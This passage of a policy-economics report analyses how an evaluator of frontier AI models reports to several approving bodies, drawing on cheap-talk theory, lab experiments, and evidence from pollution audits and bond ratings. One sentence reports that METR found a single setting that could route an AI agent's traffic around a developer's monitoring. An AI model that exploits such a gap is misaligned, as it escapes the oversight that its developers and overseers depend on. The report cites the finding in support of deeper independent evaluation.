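Suppose the evaluator wants exactly what the agency wants, so *b*₁ = 0, but has a bias of 0.5 relative to the board. With private reports, it can give the agency the exact figure, while the board learns nothing. With a public report, the average bias is 0.25 and neither body learns anything. This is another case of subversion, and the evaluator does better with separate reports.

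If the bias with the board is between 0.25 and 0.5, a public report can have two ranges, and the choice is less obvious. With private reports, the agency's expected loss is zero and the board's is 1/12. With a public report, each body's expected loss is 1/48 + *b̄*². The evaluator wants the smaller total, because its own loss is that total plus a constant. It therefore prefers the public report if

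2(1/48 + *b̄*²) < 1/12,

which means an average bias below about 0.144, or a bias with the board below about 0.29.

The two bodies will disagree about whether the report should be public. At a bias of 0.27, making it public cuts the board's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.039 but raises the agency's from zero to 0.039, because the board gains some information while the agency no longer gets exact information. The evaluator does slightly better with the public report.

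More generally, Goltsman and Pavlov find that private messages serve the sender at least as well as public ones when the average bias is large. Public messages are better when the average is small and the two biases are far apart. When both biases are small, either form can be better, and which one is better can switch back and forth as one bias shrinks. Public messages are better whenever the two biases differ but would each allow the same number of ranges in private, if that number is at least two. If the biases are identical, the two forms are equally good.

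The evaluator can also combine public and private reporting, for example by sending both bodies a summary and one of them a confidential annex. Goltsman and Pavlov work through an example in which one listener shares the sender's aims (a bias of 0) and the other has a bias of 0.25. The sender announces publicly whether the state is above or below 0.732, and privately gives the exact figure to the listener that shares its aims only if it is above. The sender's expected loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best public report and 0.146 for the best private reports.

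Sometimes withholding the exact figure from the agency makes the evaluator's announcement credible to the board, even though the agency and the evaluator have the same aims. An evaluator that announces "high" gets stricter treatment from the board than it would like, but it accepts this because the announcement lets it give the agency the exact figure. If the agency always got that figure, the announcement would matter only to the board, and the board would have no reason to believe it.

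### Laboratory tests

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the five cases on 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported "Heads" or "Tails", truthfully or not. Each listener chose one of two actions, and the payoffs depended on the action and the coin. Players earned a dollar for every 25 points, and roles and partners changed at random each round.

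The students first played 18 rounds with one listener, under six sets of payoffs. They then played 20 rounds in which two listeners received the same message. Each of these five games combined two of the earlier ones, so Battaglini and Makarov could see what adding a second listener changed. In the mutual-discipline game, for instance, a correct decision by one listener was worth −10 points to the sender on heads and +20 on tails, and the other listener's payoffs were the reverse. In both the subversion and one-sided-discipline games, the sender lost 15 points from honesty with one listener. The games differed only in the gain from honesty with the other listener, which was 10 points in the subversion game and 25 in the one-sided-discipline game.

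If messages carry no information, they should match the coin about half the time, and listeners should act on them about half the time. In an honest equilibrium, both rates should be 100%.

| Game | Truthful with each listener alone | Truthful in public | Listeners acting on the public message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97%, 96% | 100% | 98%, 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96%, 72% | 92% | 97%, 17% |
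| Mutual discipline | 43%, 63% | 94% | 95%, 92% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% | 22%, 69% |
| No communication | 72%, 63% | 56% | 55%, 70% |

Mutual discipline worked well. Senders who told a single listener the truth about half the time told two listeners the truth 94% of the time, and the listeners nearly always acted on it. Subversion was weaker than predicted, with senders still truthful in 80% of rounds instead of 50%. The senders' behavior changed, or stayed the same, as Farrell and Gibbons's model implies in all ten comparisons between a public game and one of its private halves.

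The listeners did so in eight of the ten. The worst failure came in one-sided discipline, where the listener in conflict with the sender acted on the message only 17% of the time, although 92% of the messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players looked at their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other listener, whose presence made the sender honest. That explains distrust, but not a rate as low as 17%. With the same payoffs and no second listener, the rate was 56%. Someone who ignored the message would match it about half the time, so these players were mostly acting against it.

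This is the more worrying half of the result for an approving body, because a public report helps only if each body understands why the presence of the others makes it credible. Some of these students did not understand this, even with every payoff in front of them. Mistakes became rarer with practice, especially in the games that players found hardest, but an agency will not get to practice on twenty frontier models in quick succession. The private games always came first, so the public games had more experienced players, although Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning in the private rounds.

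A second experiment, *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013), also found that public messages discipline the sender, but much less than the theory implies. Players reasoned fewer steps ahead when messages were public, and more steps ahead when they sent private messages to two listeners than to one.

Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, compared public and private recommendations on whether to invest, where the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will report and each listener's payoff depends on what the other does. Public messages were more persuasive when the listeners gained from acting alike, as expected. The two kinds of message were equally persuasive when the listeners gained from acting differently, although private messages were expected to be more persuasive in that case. One reason was that listeners invested less after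 a private message had steered them into a bad investment while the other listener had received better advice. They did not react this way when both had received the same bad advice. The setting differs from cheap talk because the sender cannot depart from its rule, but an agency that discovers it got a worse briefing than the board might well react similarly.

### Separate conditions and a shared vote

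The models of Farrell and Gibbons and of Goltsman and Pavlov fit bodies whose decisions take effect separately, such as two national regulators that each set terms for their own market. The developer's total earnings are the sum of what it earns in each country, and neither regulator needs to know what the other has decided. The models also fit the agency that sets conditions and the board that sets a testing budget, as long as neither decision changes what the other should be.

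Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, study listeners whose decisions affect each other. In their experiment, an established firm reported the size of a market to two possible competitors and had reason to understate it. The messages were more truthful than the theory implies, and the competitors recognized this. But the results were no better than without messages, because the competitors did not make good use of what they had learned.

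When the agency and the board must both approve a release, the evaluator's payoff is no longer the sum of separate payoffs from their two decisions. Suppose a release is worth 1 to the evaluator. The agency's approval is then worth 1 if the board also approves and nothing if it refuses, so no fixed number like *v*₁ can describe what the evaluator gains from persuading the agency. Goltsman and Pavlov point out that without separate, additive payoffs, listeners who receive private messages also find it harder to work out what those messages mean.

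The best case for private messages was subversion, in which the evaluator gives the agency a truthful report and gives up on informing the board. This can benefit the evaluator when the agency's decision has value by itself. With a shared vote, a truthful private report that persuades the agency gains the evaluator nothing if the board still refuses. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier ones to this kind of shared decision. Once their sender has proposed a project, it wants as much support as possible from every voter, whereas a sender facing separate decisions may want one listener to think the model safe and the other to think it dangerous.

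## Reporting to bodies that must all approve

Private messages can have an advantage over public ones when each body decides separately, but not when the bodies share a vote. Du and colleagues prove that under a shared vote, the evaluator can achieve with public messages every outcome it can achieve with private ones, however many approvals the rule requires. Public messages are strictly better for the evaluator under some rules, but the choice makes almost no difference when all the bodies must approve.

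### The model

In Du and colleagues' model, the evaluator openly chooses a test, and only the evaluator sees the result. Each party's gain or loss from a release depends on the state θ, a number between −1 and 1. The test might reveal θ exactly, or only whether θ is above some level.

After seeing the result, the evaluator decides whether to propose the release. Proposing lowers its payoff by a small amount *c*, even if the vote fails. The evaluator sends its cheap-talk messages with the proposal. The bodies then vote, and the release goes ahead if at least *k* approve.

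Du and colleagues also allow for voting errors. With a small probability ε, a coin toss replaces a body's intended vote, so a body that means to approve does so with probability 1 − ε/2. Suppose ε is 2%, there are two bodies, and one approval is enough. If only one body means to approve, the chance of release is 99.01%. If both do, it is 99.99%. The evaluator therefore still prefers to have the second body's support, though it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of release.

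The cost and the mistakes look like technical details, but the proof needs both.

### Why private messages add nothing

Because proposing a release has a cost, an evaluator does so only if it expects to gain from the release. It therefore wants the chance of release to be as high as possible. Since mistakes could make any vote the deciding one, it also wants each body to be as likely as possible to approve.

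Suppose that the evaluator reports privately, and that the agency is more likely to approve after reading "the safeguards are strict" than after reading "the safeguards are adequate". Nobody else sees the agency's copy, so changing it affects no other vote. The evaluator will therefore write "strict" every time it proposes a release, whatever the test showed. If it uses several messages, they must all be equally persuasive, so in either case the agency's vote doesn't depend on which message it gets.

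The evaluator could therefore send the agency a report with no information. If approving was the agency's best choice after each of the old messages, it is still the best choice when the agency doesn't know which message it would have received, because its expected gain is now a weighted average of its expected gains after each message. The same goes for refusing. The agency votes as before, the other bodies see no change, and the evaluator has no reason to act differently.

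Doing this for each body in turn leaves an equilibrium in which the evaluator either proposes the release with blank reports or does not propose it. A blank report has the same effect whether the bodies receive it privately or publicly, so the same releases go ahead in the same states under public reporting.

The bodies still learn something from seeing that the evaluator has proposed the release. In the earlier example with a single agency, the agency could infer from the proposal alone that the danger was below the evaluator's threshold *t*. The theorem shows only that private messages can't add to what the bodies learn from the proposal.

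Public reports can sometimes be credible. Every body reads the same report, so wording that persuades the agency to approve may lead the board to refuse. Two different reports might then win the same number of approvals, but from different bodies. If the evaluator expects the same chance of release from both reports, it has no reason to send the false one.

### Conflicting allies

To find out when this helps, Du and colleagues simplify the model by making all the gains linear. The evaluator gains θ from a release, and body *i* gains either θ + *β*ᵢ or −θ + *β*ᵢ, where *β*ᵢ is a fixed number between −1 and 1. Each body's vote then depends only on the average θ it expects, and body *i* is indifferent when that average equals *δ*ᵢ.

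Two bodies *i* and *j* are the evaluator's *conflicting allies* if *i* prefers lower values of θ, *j* prefers higher ones, and

0 < *δ*ᵢ < *δ*ⱼ < 1.

Body *i* approves if it expects θ to be at most *δ*ᵢ, and body *j* approves if it expects θ to be at least *δ*ⱼ. Each is an ally of the evaluator because it would approve some releases the evaluator wants. The two bodies conflict because no expected value of θ satisfies both. Du and colleagues have in mind a legislative committee voting on a trade bill that helps producers and hurts consumers. For an AI model, let a higher θ mean a more powerful release, which earns more money and does more harm. The board might approve only if it expects θ to be at least 0.6, and the agency only if it expects θ to be at most 0.4.

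For any positive rate of mistakes, public messages can be strictly better for the evaluator than private ones if and only if two of the bodies are conflicting allies. When two are, the theorem guarantees that the evaluator does strictly better in public for some starting beliefs about θ and some cost of proposing, though not necessarily for all.

Some of these gains are trivial. If the evaluator already has enough votes, an extra vote won by a public message matters only if another body votes the wrong way by mistake. To exclude such cases, Du and colleagues let the rate of mistakes shrink towards zero. A strict advantage then remains only if the set of expected values between 0 and 1 at which at least *k* bodies approve has a gap.

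We can add an auditor that approves whenever it expects θ to be positive. If one approval is enough, the evaluator can always rely on the auditor, so there is no gap and the disagreement between the board and the agency doesn't matter. If two approvals are required, the evaluator can win with the agency and the auditor up to 0.4, and with the board and the auditor from 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it has only the auditor, which leaves a gap, and a public message can help. If all three approvals are required, no expected value is acceptable to everyone, so there is no winning range that could have a gap.

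### An example with one required approval

Du and colleagues give a numerical example with just the board and the agency, and *k* = 1. θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the cost of proposing is close to zero. The calculations below also ignore voting mistakes.

The evaluator wants the model released exactly when θ is positive. θ is positive half the time and then averages 0.5, so the evaluator's expected gain would be 0.25. But if it tells the bodies only that θ is positive, both expect θ to be 0.5, which is too low for the board and too high for the agency, so both refuse.

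With a public message, the evaluator can do better by using a test that sorts the positive values into two groups. The middle group runs from 0.15 to 0.65 and has an average of 0.4. The outer group contains the values from 0 to 0.15 and from 0.65 to 1, and has an average of 0.6. Each group has a probability of 1/4. The evaluator announces which group θ is in. If it announces the middle group, the agency approves, and if it announces the outer group, the board does. Either announcement gets the release, so the evaluator has no reason to lie, and its expected gain is

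0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.25.

This is the most the evaluator could get under any arrangement. In Du and colleagues' description, the evaluator publicly sides with one of its two allies, chosen at random, and so wins that ally's trust.

With private messages, the bodies can learn only that the evaluator has proposed the release. The average θ across all proposed releases must therefore be high enough to persuade one of them every time. The evaluator can do this with a test that shows whether θ is above 0.2, proposing the release only if it is. The average is then 0.6, which satisfies the board. Releases happen 40% of the time, so the evaluator's expected gain is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It gives up the slightly profitable releases where θ is between 0 and 0.2.

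Du and colleagues do not calculate what the two approving bodies get, but it follows from the payoffs. A release gives the board θ − 0.6 and the agency 0.4 − θ, which add up to −0.2 whatever θ is. The bodies' combined expected loss is therefore 0.2 times the probability of release. This is 0.10 with the public message, which the evaluator prefers, and 0.08 with private ones.

The evaluator has a second private option that is just as good for it, which weakens that comparison. It can propose the release whenever θ is above −0.2, which lowers the average to 0.4 and wins the agency's vote. It then accepts some slightly unprofitable releases and again expects 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). But releases happen 60% of the time, so the bodies lose 0.12 in total, more than they lose under public reporting.

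| Arrangement | Chance of release | Evaluator | Board | Agency | Both bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public message | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Private, proposes above 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Private, proposes above −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Both must approve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the first three rows, the body that approves breaks even and the other loses. With the public message, the two bodies alternate between breaking even and losing.

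### When informing voters leaves them all worse off

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2015) gives an example where the harm from a public message does not depend on which private test the evaluator would have picked. A proposal needs two of three votes to pass. It will make exactly one voter better off by 1.1 and each of the other two worse off by 1. Nobody knows which voter will benefit, and all three are equally likely to.

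The voters are the board, the agency and the auditor. One gains 1.1 from the release and the other two lose 1 each. Without any information about which is the winner, each expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 and refuses. Suppose the evaluator, who wants the release in every case, learns who the winner is and truthfully names one of the losers. The other two each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they expect 0.05 and approve. The release always goes ahead, and each body loses 0.3 on average.

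In Alonso and Câmara's model, the politician designs an investigation and cannot misreport its results. The scheme also works as cheap talk, where the evaluator is free to misreport, because all three possible announcements get the release and the evaluator gains nothing by naming the wrong body. It does not work if the evaluator reports to each body privately. By the argument of Du and colleagues, the bodies would then learn only that the evaluator had proposed a release, which it would do in any case. All three would refuse and would be better off.

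*Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg, 2015) shows that an expert's cheap talk can lower every voter's expected payoff under any voting rule that allows the group's preferences to form a cycle, with the group preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Majority rule allows such cycles, but joint sign-off does not if the group prefers one option to another only when every member does, because each member's own preferences would then have to form the same cycle.

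One remedy is to restrict the expert to endorsing a proposal or not endorsing it. Schnakenberg (2017), in *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, finds that this avoids the worst manipulation and keeps the communication that benefits voters, although it does not prevent every case in which advice does harm. Private reporting has much the same effect in the model of Du and colleagues, because the bodies end up learning only whether the evaluator proposed the release. Private reporting can therefore protect voters by limiting the evaluator's influence.

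### How much depends on voting mistakes

Under majority rule, the result of Du and colleagues requires mistakes, though only at a tiny rate. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) studies a sender who wants to win enough votes and doesn't care about any extra ones. This sender can gain from private messages.

Suppose two of three bodies must approve. Each starts with a 45% belief that the model is safe and will approve if that belief rises above 50%. The evaluator wants the release regardless. If the model is safe, it privately tells all three bodies so. If the model is dangerous, it picks two of them at random, tells them that the model is safe, and tells the third the truth. A body that reads "safe" knows it may be one of the two victims. But it would always get this message about a safe model, and only two times out of three about a dangerous one, so its belief rises to

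0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 2/3) ≈ 55%.

It approves, and the release goes ahead every time. A public message could not achieve this, because the evaluator would call every model safe and the bodies' belief would stay at 45%.

The scheme relies on the evaluator telling one body the truth when the model is dangerous. If votes can go wrong, the evaluator wants a third vote in reserve, so it tells that body "safe" as well. The message then carries no information, as in the theorem. The two models therefore give opposite answers for a majority vote, depending on whether the evaluator tries to win a vote it probably doesn't need, as most people who have sought a committee's approval would.

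Salcedo also assumes that each listener cares whether its own action was right. An approving body might care about that if it worried about its reputation. If it cared only about whether the release went ahead, it should notice that its vote changes the result only when exactly one of the other two approves. Under this scheme that happens only when the model is dangerous, so the body should refuse.

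Neither complication arises if every body must approve. Salcedo finds that the sender loses its advantage when it has to persuade the whole audience. In the example, the evaluator would have to write "safe" to all three bodies in every case, and none of them would learn anything.

### Joint sign-off

Du and colleagues do not work out the case *k* = *n* separately, so what follows is an inference from their model.

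The proof that private messages add nothing still works if bodies make no voting mistakes and approve when they have nothing to gain or lose. Under joint sign-off, a single refusal blocks the release, so an evaluator that proposes a release needs every vote. It therefore sends each body its most persuasive message, whether or not bodies make mistakes, and can achieve in public anything it can achieve in private.

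When every body must approve, the evaluator can also do as well with private reports as with public ones. Suppose the model's danger, *x*, runs from 0 to 1, and the agency approves if it expects a danger of at most 0.3, the auditor at most 0.4, and the board at most 0.5. Suppose the evaluator has two public messages that lead all three to approve, one after which they expect a danger of 0.1 and another after which they expect 0.28. A body that knew only that the evaluator had sent one of the two would expect a danger between 0.1 and 0.28, so it would still approve. The evaluator could therefore replace both messages with "we propose the release", send this to each body privately, and still get all three approvals.

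The same reasoning applies to more complicated payoffs. If a body does not expect to lose by approving after either of two messages, it also does not expect to lose when it knows only that one of them was sent, because its expected gain is then a weighted average of its expected gains after each message. When this is true of every body, they all still approve. Since the evaluator loses something by proposing, it would not use a public message that it expected any body to reject. So public and private messages allow the same releases and serve the evaluator equally well.

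Merging messages can fail when the rule requires fewer than all the bodies to approve. In the example with one required approval, the board approved after one message and the agency after the other. If the two messages were merged, both bodies would expect a θ of 0.5 and refuse. Alonso and Câmara make the same distinction geometrically. The set of beliefs at which a single voter approves is convex, meaning that any mixture of two beliefs in the set is also in it. The overlap of convex sets is convex, so the set of beliefs at which everyone approves is convex too. The set of beliefs at which at least *k* voters approve may not be convex, because different groups of voters may supply the votes. In the linear model, the gap condition of Du and colleagues gives the same answer for joint sign-off, since the range in which every body approves cannot have a gap.

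When the two bodies are conflicting allies, requiring both to approve leads to deadlock, whether the evaluator reports privately or publicly. In this example, the board gains only from releases with θ above 0.6, and the agency only from those with θ below 0.4. If the evaluator privately told the board that θ is 0.7 and the agency that it is 0.3, both would approve if they believed it. But the evaluator would send the same two messages for any positive θ, so each body would learn only that θ is positive, expect 0.5, and refuse. A shared report also fails, because no single account of θ satisfies both. The deadlock harms neither body here, since at least one of them would veto every release even with full information.

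Voting mistakes create a small difference between public and private reporting. With ε at 2%, the evaluator can persuade one of the two bodies and hope that the other approves by accident. The chance of release after each proposal is then 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%. If the evaluator loses almost nothing by proposing, its expected payoff is 0.0025 with the public message from the earlier example and 0.0024 with private ones. This difference is why the theorem on conflicting allies covers joint sign-off when mistakes are possible, but it is too small to justify choosing one reporting procedure over the other.

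### The least willing body decides

Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study unanimous approval directly, although they do not compare public and private messages. They find that the evaluator needs only a pass-or-fail test. If two results both led it to propose the release, it would always report the one more likely to win approval, so a test that distinguished between them wouldn't help. A pass-or-fail test is enough even when the evaluator doesn't know how strict a body is. Li and Xu suggest that this finding may explain why consultants' reports on a business plan typically end with a clear recommendation for or against.

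When several bodies must all approve a release, the evaluator only needs to persuade the least willing one. Li and Xu assume that the bodies gain different amounts from a release but can always be ranked by willingness, so whenever one body approves, every more willing body does too. This assumption excludes bodies with conflicting interests, but it fits bodies that all dislike danger and differ only in how much they will accept.

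Suppose that the agency, the auditor and the board have limits of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and that each gains its limit minus *x* from the release of a model with danger *x*. As in the single-agency example, all levels of danger are equally likely and the evaluator wants the release whenever *x* is below *t*. If all three must approve, the evaluator has to satisfy the agency, which has the lowest limit, so *t* can be at most 0.6, as when the agency was alone. If two approvals are enough, the evaluator has to satisfy only the auditor and the board, so *t* can be as high as 0.8, and the expected danger of a released model is then 0.4.

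At *t* = 0.7, a proposed model has an expected danger of 0.35. Under majority approval, the release goes ahead whenever the evaluator proposes it. The agency's expected gain is 0.7 × (0.3 − 0.35) = −0.035, while the auditor expects 0.035 and the board 0.105. Under joint sign-off, the agency refuses and all three get zero. The veto spares the agency a small expected loss but deprives the other two of a larger combined gain. It also blocks very safe models that all three would have accepted, since the evaluator can't credibly distinguish them from the rest.

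Joint sign-off therefore guarantees that no model is released if any body expects to lose from it, but it also blocks some good releases. Alonso and Câmara find conditions under which every voter would still choose unanimity. The voters must agree on how to rank the possible states, and on whether they would approve the proposal in each state if they knew it was the true one. Requiring more votes then leads the politician seeking their approval to run a more informative investigation, which is worth more to the voters than the approvals they lose. But the politician in their paper can't lie about the results. The three bodies in the example also fail the second condition, because they would disagree about a model with a danger of 0.35 even if they all knew the figure.

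### The premises of the theorem

The result that public messages serve the evaluator at least as well as private ones rests on the following premises.

1. The same party learns the test result, reports on it and proposes the release. No other party reports a finding of its own.
2. The bodies vote on one release, on fixed terms, and care only about whether it goes ahead. If each body makes its own decision instead, private messages can be better for the evaluator, as Goltsman and Pavlov showed.
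3. An evaluator that proposes the release expects to gain from it, and gains equally whichever bodies approve. It has no wish to keep some body's support for another purpose, such as a future contract.
4. Every additional approval makes the release at least slightly more likely. Occasional voting mistakes ensure this under any rule, and joint sign-off ensures it without them.
5. Everyone knows which test the evaluator ran. The comparison holds for any given test, so it does not depend on the evaluator having fixed the best one in advance.
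6. Everyone knows what each party stands to gain or lose, and no body has private information about the model.
7. The messages are free, and nobody can check them. For senders who cannot misreport, Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Persuasion*, find that private communication can make adoption more likely under majority rule when voting in favor is personally costly.
8. The bodies draw the correct conclusions from what they see, including from the fact that the evaluator proposed the release. When there are several equilibria, the parties reach the one that the evaluator likes best.
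9. "Better" means better for the evaluator, not for the approving bodies or anyone affected by the release.

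## Evaluators paid by the developer

In the yes-or-no example, the evaluator wanted a release whenever the danger was below a given threshold *t*. Payment from the developer can raise that threshold. Developers often pay the people who test their models, and usually also choose them and write their contracts. Each of these powers can harm an approving body in a different way, so a rule that addresses one may not address the others.

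### What the developer's money changes

Payment can change what the evaluator wants. Suppose an evaluator would have *t* = 0.5 with no income from the developer, and payment raises this to 0.7. The agency, whose limit is 0.3, then stops following the evaluator's recommendations because they imply an expected danger of 0.35 instead of 0.25.

Making the report public does not restrain an evaluator paid by the developer if the three bodies differ only in how much danger they accept. Any wording that makes the agency more willing to approve the release also makes the other two bodies more willing. The theorem of Du and colleagues still holds in this case, but public and private reports are equally useless.

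The developer loses too. With the unpaid evaluator it could release half of all models, and with the paid one it can release none. Its ideal evaluator has a *t* of exactly 0.6, which the agency only just believes. Releases then go ahead 60% of the time, and the agency's expected gain falls from 0.025 to zero. So a developer that understands this will look for the most lenient evaluator that the agency still trusts, which is harder for outsiders to notice than one that approves everything.

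A contract can rule out fees that depend on the result, but the evaluator may still want the next contract. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the lightest of their four levels of audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000. If an evaluator charges $500,000, and a bad report lowers its chance of a second contract at the same fee from 90% to 60%, the report would cost it $150,000 in expected fees from that contract alone. Evaluators that take no money from the developer may feel similar pressure, because they need its goodwill to get access to its next model.

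A developer that chooses its evaluator can mislead an approving body even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose that each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, independently of the others. If the developer hires one of them at random, the approving body gets a false pass for 20% of dangerous models. If the developer hires all three and submits only the best report, the figure is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made this argument about bond ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). They also argued that the problem gets worse as assets become more complex, because honest raters then disagree more.

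Shopping of this kind works only if the developer can suppress the other two reports. A developer with that much control over the reports can also soften one before the approving bodies receive it. All three bodies might then have the same report, and know that they do, but it would differ from the one the evaluator wrote.

An approving body may also not know how far payment has moved the evaluator. Suppose the agency knows only that *t* is either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal chances. Weighting each average danger by how often that kind of evaluator recommends release, the agency expects

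(0.5 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.35) / (0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.308,

so it refuses. An evaluator whose *t* really is 0.5 loses its influence because the agency can't tell it apart from the other kind. The agency would listen only if the chance of facing the more biased evaluator were 5/12 or less, about 42%.

Disclosure helps with this last problem. If there is a 25% chance that the evaluator is the more biased kind, the agency follows every recommendation and expects to gain 0.010. If it knew which kind it faced, it would follow only the less biased kind's recommendations and expect to gain about 0.019. But disclosure does not make the more biased evaluator any more useful.

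### A pass mark fixed in advance

An evaluator that the agency would otherwise ignore can sometimes regain credibility by learning less from its test. In Li and Xu's model, the evaluator publicly commits to a test but can lie about the result. They show that when the evaluator and the agency prefer the same direction, such as safer models, the evaluator's best test is a simple pass mark.

Suppose the test shows only whether the danger is below a pass mark *p*, and the evaluator learns nothing else. A pass persuades the agency if *p* is at most 0.6, the same limit that applied to *t*. After a fail, the danger lies somewhere between *p* and 1, with an average of (1 + *p*)/2. The evaluator has no reason to report a pass if this average is at least *t*, which means

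*p* ≥ 2*t* − 1.

With *t* = 0.7, the pass mark must be at least 0.4, so any pass mark from 0.4 to 0.6 makes the report credible. However, the same evaluator would persuade nobody if it knew the exact danger.

At a pass mark of 0.5, for example, a model that fails has an expected danger of 0.75. The evaluator would expect to lose 0.05 from releasing it, so it reports the failure. If the evaluator saw the exact figures, it would want to release failed models with a danger between 0.5 and 0.7, and would lie about them. It tells the truth because it can't tell these models apart from the more dangerous ones.

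| Pass mark | Agency (limit 0.3) | Auditor (limit 0.4) | Board (limit 0.5) | Evaluator (*t* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.240 |

The table gives each party's expected gain when all three bodies must approve. The evaluator would choose a pass mark of 0.6, which leaves the agency no expected gain. The agency would choose 0.4, which gives it 0.04. It would prefer 0.3, its own limit, which would give it 0.045 if the evaluator reported results truthfully. But a model that failed at 0.3 would have an expected danger of only 0.65, so the evaluator would report it as a pass.

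Much therefore depends on who sets the pass mark. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that lawmakers define the risks that need independent evaluation, that standards bodies define what evaluators test against, and that neither run the tests. In the example, an agency that set the pass mark itself would get most of the benefit of full information, even if the developer paid the evaluator.

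This stops working once *t* exceeds 0.8, because the pass mark would then have to be above 0.6 to keep the evaluator honest and at most 0.6 to persuade the agency. No other kind of test could satisfy both conditions either. A pass mark passes the safest models, so of all the tests that pass a given share of models, it gives the lowest average danger among the passes and the highest among the failures.

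Li and Xu also find that the evaluator can benefit when some releases become worse for it. Suppose *t* is 0.9, and a new law makes the evaluator pay a penalty of 0.1 after the release of any model with a danger above 0.6. Without the law, a model that fails at 0.6 has an expected danger of 0.8, so the evaluator would gain 0.1 from its release and would report a pass. With the law, the evaluator would gain nothing from releasing it, so the pass mark becomes credible. The evaluator's expected gain rises from zero to 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.36. A larger penalty would also make lower pass marks credible, as the agency wants.

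The harder requirement is that the evaluator must learn nothing beyond the result. Someone who tests a model's ability to break into networks sees transcripts, near misses and the point at which each attempt failed, and can guess from these whether a failed model only just failed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria before they see any results, as scientists do when they register a study in advance. This stops the evaluator from moving the pass mark afterwards, but not from learning more than the result. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected, which is sensible for a new technology but hard to reconcile with a test fixed in advance.

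The same tension affects embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as employees do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should start hosting them now, citing weaknesses that evaluators without such access would probably have missed. For example, during three weeks at Anthropic, the non-profit evaluator METR found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's traffic around the company's monitoring. Such findings are a strong argument for deep access. But in Li and Xu's model, a heavily biased evaluator has more opportunities to distort its report when it knows more, so deep access makes it more important that the evaluator's income does not depend on the developer.

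### Pollution audits and bond ratings

Much of the best evidence on how payment affects evaluators comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement there for two years and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

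In the other group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so differences in honesty between firms don't fully explain the improvement. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

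The trial changed several things together, so a government can't learn from it which ones are safe to leave out. It also dealt with pollution readings, which a second technician could repeat. A frontier evaluator's finding that a model can carry out a certain attack is somewhat like a pollution reading, but nobody has a correct answer to compare with the evaluator's judgement that the safeguards are adequate, which makes it difficult to pay for accuracy in that judgement.

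Bond ratings are closer to that kind of judgement. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate packages of mortgages, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed along with the housing market. The crisis alone doesn't prove that payment was to blame, because many people the banks didn't pay also misjudged American mortgages.

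In 1970, the credit-rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. They rose mainly for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had more to gain from being generous.

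In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. A leading rating agency used a statistical model to calculate how much of each bundle deserved the top rating, but it often departed from the result, usually by giving the top rating to a larger share. The adjustments were larger where the model had produced a smaller share, and bundles with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An approving body could check an evaluator's report for the same pattern, in which solid measurements are followed by a more reassuring conclusion than they seem to support.

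### Fees and contracts today

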